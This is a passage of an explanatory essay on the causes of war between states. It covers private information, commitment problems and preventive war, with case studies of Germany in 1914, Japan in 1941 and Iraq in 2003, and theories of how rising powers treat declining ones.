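The rival cannot prove that it is ready to fight just by saying so, because a reluctant rival would make the same claim in the hope of getting $40 instead of $20. Fearon finds this problem in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warning had little effect in Berlin. The German chancellor did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how firmly he had backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly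 what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

A government can make its warnings more believable by taking a step that harms it or puts it at risk, such as mobilising troops or staking its reputation at home. But mobilisation is convincing largely because it creates a risk of war that a less determined government would not accept.

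### Strength, resolve and future growth

In the example, the first state knows the odds of victory but not its rival's resolve, or willingness to bear the costs of a war. Fey and Ramsay (2011) contrast models of this kind with models in which the odds of victory, which depend on present strength, are unknown. Future growth is harder to judge than present strength because even the rising state does not know how fast it will grow.

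Misjudged strength contributed to the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to far more than 100 percent, which left little or no room for a settlement. Fearon attributes much of the disagreement to Japan's private information. Japanese leaders knew what a decade of army reform had achieved, and their intelligence service had shown them clearly where Russia was weak in the region. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining in detail how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

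In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) argues that both strong and weak states keep military secrets to preserve the advantage that secrecy gives on the battlefield. The difficulty of being believed cannot fully explain this secrecy, because states can sometimes prove their strength easily. During difficult negotiations in 1887, for example, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria.

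In *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori model two states that have no secrets at the start. Both gain by keeping the other guessing about how heavily they have armed, even though this creates a risk of war. If a rival felt certain that a state had armed, that state could save its money and still collect the concessions, so the rival has no good reason to be certain.

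No government can reveal its country's future growth, because nobody knows it. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states foresee power shifts, and has them estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often, which suggests that models that assume perfect foresight predict too many wars. A worried government loses little by waiting a year to see whether its rival's growth continues, unless the shift is fast, in which case it may lose the chance to act.

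### Why parity may be hardest to judge

Uncertainty about resolve is no particular reason to fear parity. If the first state's chance of winning in the example rises from 50 to 70 percent, the two demands worth considering become $80 and $100, and war becomes worth $50 to it. At either level of power, the larger demand makes sense only if the rival is more than 60 percent likely to be reluctant.

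Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, considers uncertainty about the chance of victory. He argues that information asymmetries are greatest near parity, making militarised conflict more likely there, and reports statistical evidence for this. A simple calculation shows why this pattern is plausible. Suppose one state has 100 units of strength, and its estimate of its rival's strength could be wrong by 30 percent in either direction. If the estimate is 20, the true figure lies between 14 and 26, so the rival is much weaker either way. If the estimate is 95, the true figure lies between about 67 and 124, so either state could be the stronger. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, the range of possible chances is nearly twice as wide in the second case.

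This would explain the link between parity and war without Organski's claim that a challenger waits for a real chance of victory.

Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, found the opposite effect. Using a new measure of uncertainty about the outcome of a war, they found that greater uncertainty was associated with fewer conflicts, which they attribute to caution. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Reed's uncertainty comes from one side knowing something the other does not, while Bas and Schub study the element of chance in war. Two governments that both think each side has an even chance of winning are very uncertain about the outcome, but they agree on the odds. Near parity, chance and hidden information may both matter more, with chance discouraging war and hidden information making it more likely, so a count of wars near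 parity cannot show how much either contributes.

Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the uncertainty that is supposed to cause wars must also be present between states that stay at peace, because a government that could tell its determined rivals from its reluctant ones would adjust its demands. In the example above, the same demand leads to war or peace depending on a fact that the government making it cannot see, and that outside researchers usually cannot see either. If Gartzke is right, private information may explain why wars happen at all, but it will not help much in predicting which crises become wars.

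### Weapons programmes that can be hidden

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments rather than economic growth. Because governments choose whether to arm, a rival can deter them from arming if it can see what they are doing.

In a simplified version of their argument, a strong state suspects a weak one of building a new weapon. The finished weapon would let the weak state extract concessions worth 40, but the programme would cost it 20. A preventive war would end the programme, but the strong state would lose 15 and the weak state 30.

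If the programme is visible, the strong state will attack as soon as building begins, because losing 15 is better than losing 40. The weak state knows it would then have lost 50 for nothing, so it does not build. A credible threat of preventive war can therefore keep the peace.

If the programme can be hidden, this arrangement breaks down:

1. If the strong state never attacks without proof, the weak state gains by building in secret, since 40 is more than 20.
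2. If the weak state is sure to build, the strong state should attack even without proof.
3. If the strong state is sure to attack, the weak state should save the cost of the programme.
4. If the weak state is sure not to build, the strong state has no reason to attack, which leads back to the start.

Both states therefore act unpredictably in the only stable outcome. The weak state builds with a probability of 37.5 percent, which makes the strong state's expected cost of waiting (0.375 × 40) equal to the cost of war. The strong state attacks half the time, which makes the weak state's expected gain from building (0.5 × 40) equal to the cost of the programme. In 62.5 percent of attacks, the weak state is not building anything.

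Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that is not arming. The threat of war deters the weak state more often, but the strong state cannot see when this has happened. If the strong state lost only 5 by going to war in this example, the weak state would arm just 12.5 percent of the time, and seven attacks in eight would be mistaken.

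Inspections do not have to be perfect to prevent this. If the strong state attacked only on proof, a chance of discovery above about 29 percent would make the secret programme a bad bet for the weak state. But the strong state must also believe the inspectors are that good. Outsiders may find progress in AI harder to verify than a weapons plant. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes private information as one source of danger in a race for superintelligence, though it gives more weight to commitment problems.

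### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American-led invasion of Iraq as their main case. The United States feared that Iraq was secretly rebuilding its nuclear programme, and American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that it could have a weapon within the decade. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that it had ended the programme in 1991. Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States acted rationally on its mistaken suspicion, since it expected a nuclear Iraq to be much harder to coerce and expected to lose little by fighting.

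Iraq could not easily prove that the suspected weapons programme did not exist, and Saddam Hussein later told his American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak Iraq was. The ambiguity about Iraq's weapons, which was meant to deter Iran, helped to provoke the United States.

One objection is that the evidence was improving when the war began. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began within two weeks. Defenders of the model can reply that even a small remaining doubt is enough to justify war if the feared shift is large and the expected losses from fighting are small. If war would bring a loss of 2 and the shift a loss of 40, a 5 percent suspicion justifies an attack. This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory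 hard to refute, since outsiders cannot observe how large a loss a government feared.

The political scientist David Lake doubts that the mistakes were rational. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), he argues that both governments held biased beliefs and that American leaders gave too little thought to what it would cost to govern Iraq after victory. If they had expected a long and expensive occupation, the same suspicion might not have led them to war. Debs and Monteiro defended their interpretation on the blog *The Duck of Minerva*, where Lake replied.

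Other critics think the weapons were not decisive. Ahsan Butt argued in 2019 that the United States fought mainly to demonstrate its power after the attacks of September 2001. If so, it might have invaded even knowing for certain that Iraq had no weapons programme. The case shows that a strong state can attack on a mistaken suspicion, but it is weaker evidence that hidden information caused the war.

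### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s, American analysts twice predicted a Soviet lead that never came. By the usual account, ten new heavy bombers flew past the crowd at a Moscow air show in July 1955, turned around out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American estimates soon projected as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, but the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 that year.

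American fears of a missile gap followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. An American intelligence estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the American estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 existing launchers. The true number was about four, while the United States had several dozen missiles.

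The analysts estimated what Soviet industry could build, but the Soviet government chose to build much less. It decided against building its first, clumsy missile in large numbers and waited for better ones. This supports Debs and Monteiro's point that many power shifts result from governments' choices. Analysts can infer little about such choices from projected industrial capacity, especially when a government wants to look stronger than it is.

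### How Britain judged its own decline

Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* (1988) describes how the British government struggled to see its own decline between 1895 and 1905. It finds that no one was responsible for assessing the country's overall position, and that each department used its own measure. The Treasury worried about how much more it could tax and borrow, the Admiralty compared its battleships with those of the next two naval powers, and the War Office calculated how many troops Russia's new railways could bring towards India. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, pointed to disappointing exports as evidence that Britain needed tariffs, and his free-trade opponents answered with more favourable statistics.

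Officials therefore recognised decline at different times in different fields, and sometimes adjusted to it without saying so. In the early 1900s the Admiralty in effect stopped counting the United States as a possible enemy, because it could no longer hope to match the American navy and the European ones at the same time.

In Gilpin's account, a declining dominant state is tempted by preventive war because it knows its position will worsen. The British officials Friedberg studied did not agree that this was true of Britain, which may have helped Britain accommodate the United States peacefully, though distance and Canada's vulnerability were also good reasons not to fight. German leaders before 1914 were much more certain that Russia was outgrowing Germany.

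### Does better intelligence calm rivals?

New information can make a state less uncertain and still raise the risk of war, as Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, shows. In his model, one state makes a demand without knowing its chance of winning, and its rival does know. Suppose that the state initially regards every chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and that war would cost each side a tenth of what is at stake. It then does best to demand 90 percent, and the risk of war is 80 percent. (The risk is this high because the state knows nothing at all about the odds.)

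Suppose the state loses a skirmish, or its spies report that the rival's army is better than expected. Its uncertainty, measured by the variance of its estimate, falls by a third. It reduces its demand to 70 percent, but the risk of war rises to 84 percent, because the rival is now more likely to be strong enough to refuse even the smaller demand. Good news lowers the risk to about 67 percent. Good and bad news are equally likely, so news reduces the average risk slightly, to about 76 percent, but makes war more likely half the time.

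Better intelligence reassured President Eisenhower. From 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the pictures showed far fewer bombers than the projections implied, which helped him resist demands for a much larger build-up. But he could not publish the evidence without admitting to the flights, so public fear of a missile gap lasted into the 1960 election. Khrushchev had good reason for rejecting Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each country let the other photograph it from the air, since the photographs would have exposed his bluff.

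In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the Kennedy administration's deputy secretary of defense, announced in a speech that the American nuclear force was far superior to the Soviet one. This reassured Americans but publicly exposed the Soviet Union's inferiority. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to repair the imbalance quickly.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, transparency preserves peace because the weaker state can choose not to build a weapon. Economic growth is harder to give up. If a rival's growth is real and rapid, an accurate forecast confirms the declining state's fear and may remove the doubt that had led it to wait.

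## The historical record of preventive war

Scholars disagree about how often the leaders of declining states have acted on accurate forecasts of a rival's growth by going to war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Andrew Kydd wrote in 1997 that preventive wars over the future motives of a currently benign state "almost never happen". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Kydd meant wars that did not arise from an existing quarrel, while all the wars Taylor described did.

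### Levy's preventive motive

Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), proposed that scholars study the preventive motive as one cause of war among several, rather than treat preventive war as a type of war. Leaders have this motive when they believe their state is losing military power relative to a rising rival and fear what will follow. Levy expected the motive to be stronger when the decline is fast, the state will end up much weaker than its rival, a later war seems likely, and leaders think they could win now with acceptable losses.

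He added that a state with a very large lead over a weak but growing rival has less reason to attack, because the threat is still remote. In the bargaining model, a strong declining state is the easiest to provoke, but only once its rival's growth has begun to change each side's odds of winning a war.

The label "preventive war" would fit a war if fear of decline were enough to cause it, but Levy says in *Preventive War* (2011) that he can think of no such case. The fear can still be necessary for a war, which one can test by asking whether the state would have fought at that time if it had expected to keep its position. Levy's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. The year before, Egypt had arranged to buy a large supply of Soviet-bloc weapons through Czechoslovakia, and Israel feared what the Egyptian army could do once it had learned to use them. But Israeli leaders also believed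 another war with Egypt was coming anyway, and they had at first failed to get comparable arms from France or the United States. Without those two conditions, the arms sale might not have led to war.

Nobody can directly check whether a war was preventive. The best evidence is what leaders said in private before the war, because an aggressor has good reason to describe its war afterwards as a necessary precaution.

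### Copeland's declining power

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the state most likely to start a major war is the dominant military power, once its leaders believe that its decline will be deep and inevitable. Copeland separates military power from economic power and from "potential" power, which includes population, territory and raw materials, and argues that all three affect whether leaders expect such a decline. A state with the best army but a smaller population and territory than its rival has the most to fear, because it will have little to rebuild with once its military lead begins to shrink.

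The number of great powers also matters. If there are several, a declining state must be much stronger than each of the others before it will risk a major war, since it may have to fight a coalition or leave itself vulnerable to a state that stayed out of the war. If there are only two, a declining state might attack even when it is only equal to its rival.

Organski expected a dissatisfied challenger to attack near parity and the leader to defend the order it had made. In Copeland's theory, by contrast, the rising state should avoid war because its position improves with time, and the leader has reason to attack while it is still clearly ahead. Gilpin had already said that a declining leader might attack, but he treated this as one of several options.

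Part of the disagreement comes from the word "dominant". Copeland uses it for the strongest military power, which in 1914 was Germany. Organski considered Britain the dominant power and Germany its challenger. Both theories therefore fit the First World War, with Germany as the attacker, but for opposite reasons. Choosing between them requires knowing which country German leaders feared and whether they expected Germany's relative power to grow.

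### Germany in 1914

Russia rebuilt its army after losing to Japan in 1905. Its "Great Programme", which the tsar approved in the summer of 1914, was to add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917, an increase of about 40 percent. French loans were paying for railways towards the German border. According to *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914* (Moran, 2002), the railways alarmed German planners because Germany intended to send almost its whole army against France before turning east, and every day that Russia saved in mobilising left Germany a day less to defeat France. Levy writes that German military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together.

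Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later said that in the spring of 1914 Moltke had told him Russia would finish arming in two or three years, Germany could still cope for the moment, and Jagow should direct policy towards an early war. Jagow said he refused. On 7 July 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his secretary, Kurt Riezler, that the future belonged to Russia, which kept growing. In 1918 Bethmann Hollweg said privately that the war had been, "in a certain sense", preventive.

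Some of this evidence is weak. Historians suspect that Riezler rewrote his diary entries for July 1914, and by 1918 Bethmann had good reason to present his decision as forced on him. Moltke's remark doesn't have this problem because he made it in 1912, before the war.

*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) contains opposing views on how much such fears explain. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because this might be its last good chance to fight Russia. Trachtenberg accepts that the Germans thought in preventive terms but finds similar thinking in Russia and France. He also doubts that Germany had decided on a European war at the start of the July crisis. According to a record from those days, the Kaiser, the chancellor and the army leaders agreed that Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly. If they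 believed this, they risked a European war without planning to start one.

Stephen Schuker, in the same forum, rejects the word "preventive". German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, he says, and a vague danger at some unknown date is not enough. Fritz Fischer, whose books of the 1960s blamed Germany for the war, also rejected the word. He would have accepted it only if Russia had really intended to attack within a few years. Levy's answer to Fischer was that the motive concerns what the attacker believed, whatever the other side intended. This seems right. Schuker's evidence suggests that the fear was exaggerated, which matters a great deal for deciding who was to blame, but people act on exaggerated fears too. (Robert Jervis, who edited the forum, thinks the Germans had real reason to worry.)

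In *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, John Vasquez sets a stricter standard that requires the preventive motive to be the primary cause and any others to be clearly subordinate. The war of 1914 seems unlikely to meet it, because Austria had its own quarrel with Serbia and Germany feared losing its only important ally.

Levy's test supports the more modest conclusion that fear of decline was probably necessary for the German decision, but was not sufficient. Germany had restrained Austria in earlier Balkan crises, and without the Russian build-up Bethmann would have had much less reason to stop doing so. But Moltke had wanted war for at least nineteen months without getting it. The murder of the Austrian archduke brought Austria in and gave the German government a cause the public would accept. Even then Bethmann insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, partly because he thought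 the Social Democrats would vote money only for a defensive war.

This evidence favours Copeland over Organski on motive, because in 1914 German leaders talked more about Russia's growth than about taking Britain's place. Russia's behaviour is harder to explain. If it was going to be much stronger by 1917, it should have given way in 1914 and waited. Levy raises this puzzle without solving it. Perhaps Russia, which had already backed down over the Balkans in 1909, thought it would lose Serbia if it did so again.

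### Japan in 1941

In July 1941 Japan, which had been fighting in China since 1937, moved troops into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice became a complete oil embargo, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined it. Japan had been buying roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. On 31 July Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil stocks would last about two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. He argued for striking soon, though he admitted he was not sure Japan would win.

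Japan's navy was also growing weaker relative to the American fleet. In July 1940 the US Congress had voted to enlarge that fleet by about 70 percent, and Japanese planners could estimate when the new ships would be ready.

| Year | Japanese fleet as a share of the American fleet (Japanese forecast) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% |
| 1942 | 65% |
| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

By these figures Japan would have lost little by waiting until 1942, since the steep fall came afterwards. But the fleet was using up its oil reserve even in harbour, and the weather for landings in South-East Asia would get worse over the winter, so the planners wanted to begin by early December.

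Japan could have accepted the American terms, which in late November included withdrawal from China and Indochina. It could also have waited and hoped for a German victory in Europe. On 5 November the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, told a conference attended by the emperor that Japan would become a third-class nation in two or three years if it did nothing. The conference decided to go to war if the talks had failed by the beginning of December. Japan would seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Its leaders assumed that the United States would intervene, so they decided to attack the American fleet as well. They hoped to hold a defensive line across the Pacific until the Americans grew tired and negotiated.

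Copeland interprets Japan's attack on the United States as a desperate preventive war that Japan's leaders chose as the lesser of two evils. Levy agrees, but calls it an important exception because weaker states rarely attack a stronger rival whose advantage is growing. He cites psychological evidence that people take bigger risks when they expect a loss than when they expect a gain. Japan also does not fit Copeland's 2000 theory very well, since it was dominant only in the western Pacific. In his 1987 article, Levy suggested that both governments may have been acting preventively. In this view, Japan wanted to secure its regional superiority while it still could, and the United States imposed sanctions partly to protect its global position from Japanese expansion.

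Japan would almost certainly not have attacked in December 1941 if it had expected to keep its oil supply and its naval strength relative to the United States. Fear of decline was therefore again a necessary cause of war. But Japan's own conquests had caused much of the decline, and the United States offered to restore trade if Japan gave them up. The army would not leave China after four years of fighting and heavy losses. Japanese leaders could also reasonably fear that the United States might restore their oil and later cut it off again, which was a commitment problem on the American side. Even so, fear of decline led to war only because Japan's leaders refused to give up their conquests.

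### Rising powers whose growth stalls

In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Beckley argues that the most dangerous kind of country over the past 150 years has been the "peaking power", a rising power whose boom has slowed but not yet stopped. The boom gives it the means to challenge others, and the long slowdown gives it a reason to try to revive its rise by force. He looks at long booms that ended in a protracted slowdown and traces what the governments did next. His cases include American expansion in the 1890s and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, and in an interview with Tufts Now (2022) he also named Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941.

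This differs from Copeland's theory, in which a declining state fears losing a dominant position. A peaking power need not have been dominant, and it fears that it will never reach the position it expected. The claim also covers more than war, which makes the pattern easier to find. Beckley says in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* that such states became more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad. The United States fought Spain in 1898 but not Britain, the leading power of the day, so the case is evidence about expansion more than about wars between great powers.

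Germany is a doubtful example of a slowing economy leading to war, because its economy was still growing well just before 1914 and its generals worried mainly about Russia's growth. Postwar Japan is a counterexample to any simple link between slowdown and war. Its growth fell by more than half after 1973 and it attacked nobody, although it also had American protection and strong reasons to keep it.

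Much of the published criticism concerns how Beckley applies the idea to China. Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors argued in 2022 that China's power had not peaked and that its leaders therefore had no reason to rush. Evan Medeiros, a former White House adviser on Asia, argued in 2024 that Xi does not believe China has peaked, whatever foreign economists think. If Medeiros is right, Beckley's mechanism cannot be working yet, since it depends on what leaders expect. In the Tufts interview, Beckley said China had a window of opportunity "this decade" to attack Taiwan. As of October 2026, China had not attacked, but the period he described had not ended.

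### Declining states that did not attack

Germany passed up several opportunities for preventive war before 1914. Levy notes that Moltke's uncle, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, urged preventive action against France in 1867 and against Russia in 1887. Bismarck, who compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death, refused both times. In 1905, Russia's defeat by Japan left France without a useful ally, but Germany did not attack, even though the moment was far better than 1914. Over these decades, the political leaders' willingness to act on the generals' fears changed more than the fears themselves.

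France stayed out of the war between Prussia and Austria in 1866, though the winner was likely to unite much of Germany. Britain cut its commitments and accommodated the United States around 1900. In 1936 Britain and France still had stronger forces than Germany, but they let Hitler send troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had agreed to keep demilitarised. Levy argues that British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, because their own rearmament would catch up. He also cites the political scientist Scott Silverstone, who found that British leaders feared a successful attack would lead to a peace that few people accepted as legitimate.

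Britain around 1900, and Britain and France in 1936, were democracies, which suggests another explanation. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, although declining authoritarian leaders had preferred to do so. In his model, a declining democracy accommodates a rising democracy but responds to a rising authoritarian state by forming defensive alliances or building up its own military. He allowed that authoritarian states do not always attack, and gave France in 1866 as an exception.

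There are good reasons to expect democracies to fight fewer preventive wars. Elected leaders face the political consequences of a war at once, but they can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. However, Levy (2008), in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, considers the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars too strong, and Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt is an obvious problem for it. Silverstone adds the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he describes as the first preventive war by a democracy. Schweller's defenders can reply that he was writing about rivals of similar strength. That excludes Iraq but leaves few cases to test his claim, and nuclear weapons may explain why democracies held back in those since 1945.

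American opinion about Iraq also suggests that the restraint is weaker than Schweller thought. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports polls from before the invasion in which 66 percent of Americans preferred deterrence and 25 percent preferred preventive war. In November 2003, 76 percent still agreed that the United States should not attack states that posed no imminent threat. But support for preventive war rose sharply when the questions described a specific threat.

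### When the motive is enough

Fear of decline appears in the private discussions before many wars, so the motive is common. Estimating how often it leads to war is much harder, because it also requires counting the times when leaders felt this fear and did nothing, and a general's rejected proposal leaves less evidence than an invasion. In the German cases, the same fear recurred over half a century, and leaders chose not to act on it more often than they went to war.

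Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, concludes that the preventive motive leads to war only when combined with existing hostility or a conflict of interests. He thinks Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is the clearest case of a power shift leading to an attack almost by itself. But he doubts that Israel would have attacked if the reactor had been in Egypt, with which it had signed a peace treaty two years earlier.

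## Whether rising powers prey on declining ones or support them

A state that starts a preventive war fears what its rival will do once the rival is stronger. The bargaining models assume that the rival will then take whatever its strength allows. Joshua Shifrinson's *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018) examines when rising states really do this, and finds that they sometimes have good reason to support a declining state instead. His *Partnership or Predation* (2020) summarizes the argument that a rising state generally supports a declining one that it can use against another great power, and preys on one that it can't. "Rising" here means gaining power relative to the other state, so it includes a state that is already well ahead, as the United States was in 1990.

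### Four strategies

Shifrinson's predation theory uses two variables to explain how a rising state treats a declining one. The declining state's strategic value, meaning its usefulness as a partner against other great powers, determines whether the rising state supports it or preys on it. Its military posture, meaning the ability of its conventional forces to defend its interests and punish an attacker, determines how far the rising state takes that support or predation.

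| | Weak military posture | Robust military posture |
|---|---|---|
| **High strategic value** | Strengthening: costly, sustained support | Bolstering: limited support as needs arise |
| **Low strategic value** | Relegation: rapid removal from the great-power ranks | Weakening: gradual erosion of its position |

A useful declining state with weak forces may collapse, and a little aid will not prevent that, so the rising state has to spend heavily to support it. One with strong forces needs less help, and too much might encourage it to start a conflict with a third power or frighten other states into allying against the pair.

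If a declining rival is neither useful nor well defended, the rising state can push it out of the great-power ranks at little risk, and Shifrinson expects it to use every means short of open force to do so. If the rival can still fight back, the rising state will be more patient. Defence-in-Depth's *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations* (2018) gives lopsided arms control in the 1980s as an example. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

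A rising state can have reason to attack a rival that is already declining. The political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro explains that rising states, like declining ones, fear the future, because a declining rival may recover or join another power's coalition.

Weak forces therefore bring a declining state more help if the rising state needs it, and worse treatment if it does not.

### Britain after 1945

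In 1945 Britain was much weaker than the United States and the Soviet Union, but officials in both countries still counted it as a third great power, and each country could hope for British help against the other. The theory predicts that both would give Britain limited support as long as its forces remained capable.

American policy toward Britain fits this pattern well. In 1945 and 1946 the United States gave limited help, mainly a loan of $3.75 billion. Early in 1947 Britain's economy came close to collapse and its military position in western Europe and the Mediterranean declined sharply. The United States then committed much more. Britain received $3.2 billion of the $13 billion in Marshall Plan aid, and in 1948 American strategists took steps to protect the British Isles. The timing matches a move from bolstering to strengthening, but American fear of the Soviet Union was growing in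 the same months and might alone explain the larger effort. The loan also did harm, because its terms required Britain to let holders of sterling exchange it for dollars from July 1947. This drained Britain's reserves so fast that the government suspended the exchange after five weeks.

The Soviet half of the case is much weaker. Shifrinson argues that the Soviet Union bolstered Britain in 1945 and 1946, tried to strengthen it in early 1947, and turned to predation late that year, when Britain had clearly sided with the United States. His evidence includes reports from 1944 and 1945 in which the Soviet diplomats Maxim Litvinov, Andrei Gromyko and Ivan Maisky expected Britain and the United States to become rivals. He also points out that Stalin held back the communist parties of France and Italy.

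In *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, the introduction to a roundtable on the book, Larson finds this unpersuasive. She thinks Stalin showed restraint in the west because he wanted a free hand in Poland. From September 1945 to October 1946 his government kept demanding a share of Italy's former colonies, and it also sought a base on the Turkish Straits. Both demands threatened Britain's position in the Mediterranean. Litvinov himself wrote to Stalin that they would need strong American support "to knock Britain down from her positions", which is nearly the opposite of supporting Britain against the United States. Forecasts from 1944 and 1945 are also poor evidence of what Stalin was trying to do in early 1947.

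Stacie Goddard, another contributor, doubts the label for the later period as well. In late 1947 the Soviet Union founded the Cominform, an organisation of communist parties, and purged governments in eastern Europe. She thinks these steps look more like an effort to secure the Soviet bloc than an attack on Britain's rank.

Goddard also objects that "strategic value" covers too much. It includes whether the declining state is politically available as a partner, which a change of government can alter. Shifrinson's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Dilemmas of decline, risks of rise*, used a simpler variable, the number of great powers. Strategic value can explain why Soviet policy changed in a year when that number stayed the same, but it also makes the theory easier to fit to events afterwards.

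### The Soviet Union, 1989 to 1991

By 1989 the United States did not need Soviet help against any other great power, so the theory predicts that it would prey on the Soviet Union, and that how intensely it did so would depend on Soviet forces in Europe. Shifrinson finds that American officials were cautious when the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989 but became much bolder from late January 1990, as the Soviet Union lost its hold on eastern Europe. President George H. W. Bush's administration pressed for a united Germany inside NATO and opposed any new European security body that might replace the alliance. It refused Mikhail Gorbachev's request for a loan of $15 billion to $20 billion. By March, officials were exploring how to extend NATO's reach into eastern Europe.

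In the summer of 1991, when the Soviet Union itself began to break up, the United States eased its pressure on Moscow. It feared a disorderly collapse in a country with many nuclear weapons, and it kept backing Gorbachev over his rival Boris Yeltsin. The Soviet second-strike force had not stopped the United States from pushing Soviet power out of central Europe the year before.

The archives support Shifrinson's claim that American officials saw an opportunity and took it, but their motive is less certain. Larson notes that the memoranda Shifrinson relies on usually came from lower-level officials. She also cites a different account by Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who both worked on Bush's National Security Council staff. They say that Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, wanted Gorbachev to succeed and hoped to build a wider European community, and that public pressure in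 the two Germanies drove unification once people could cross the border. They add that the Soviet Union still had more than 400,000 troops in East Germany in early 1990, which makes it harder to call its posture weak.

Zelikow and Rice helped make the policy, so they have reason to describe it favorably. But the two accounts agree on most of what the United States did. A government seeking a stable Europe would have wanted Germany in NATO just as much as one seeking to demote the Soviet Union. The refused loan is better evidence of predation, although officials could also have doubted that the Soviet economy would use the money well.

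### How declining powers respond

*Graceful Decline*, by Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011), compares eighteen cases of "acute relative decline" since 1870. They count a case when a great power drops in the ranking of great powers by share of world output and stays down for at least five years. They ask whether each declining power retrenched, meaning it cut its foreign commitments to match its reduced means. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their Belfer Center summary for policymakers, gives the totals.

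| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The declining state retrenched | 11 to 15 of 18 | 61–83% |
| A retrenching state regained its rank | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| A state that did not retrench regained its rank | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| War broke out close to the change of rank | 1 to 4 of 18 | 6–22% |

Retrenchment was often mild. Over five years, declining states still increased military spending by 2.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent in other states. Their military personnel fell by 0.8 percent, while other states' rose by 2.1 percent. Declining states were also 26 percent less likely to start a dispute. The faster a state declined, the more it retrenched. In these cases, leaders more often responded to fast decline with caution, though it may still strengthen the temptation to attack, as Levy expected.

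The evidence that retrenchment restores a state's rank is thin. Even if retrenchment made no difference, there would be about a 27 percent chance that all six recoveries would occur among the fifteen states that retrenched. A state can also regain its rank because its rival weakens.

The low rate of war and Allison's twelve wars in sixteen cases measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. MacDonald and Parent include any lasting change of rank among the great powers, even between two states with no quarrel, and they count only wars close to the change.

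Their book *Twilight of the Titans* (2018) reduces the list to sixteen cases, which Defense One (2018) describes as a mix of declines by leading powers and by mid-level states. According to an H-Diplo review, the book implies that writers who call war probable are raising the alarm over a rare event. In *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020), Robert Ross argues that almost none of the states feared for its survival when it retrenched, so the list leaves out the situations in which preventive war is most tempting. The exception is Britain in 1908, which Ross would not count as retrenching because it was building dreadnoughts and raising its naval budget to keep ahead of Germany. MacDonald and Parent could answer that Britain was able to concentrate on Germany because it had cut back elsewhere, above all in the Americas.

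### Why Britain gave way to the United States

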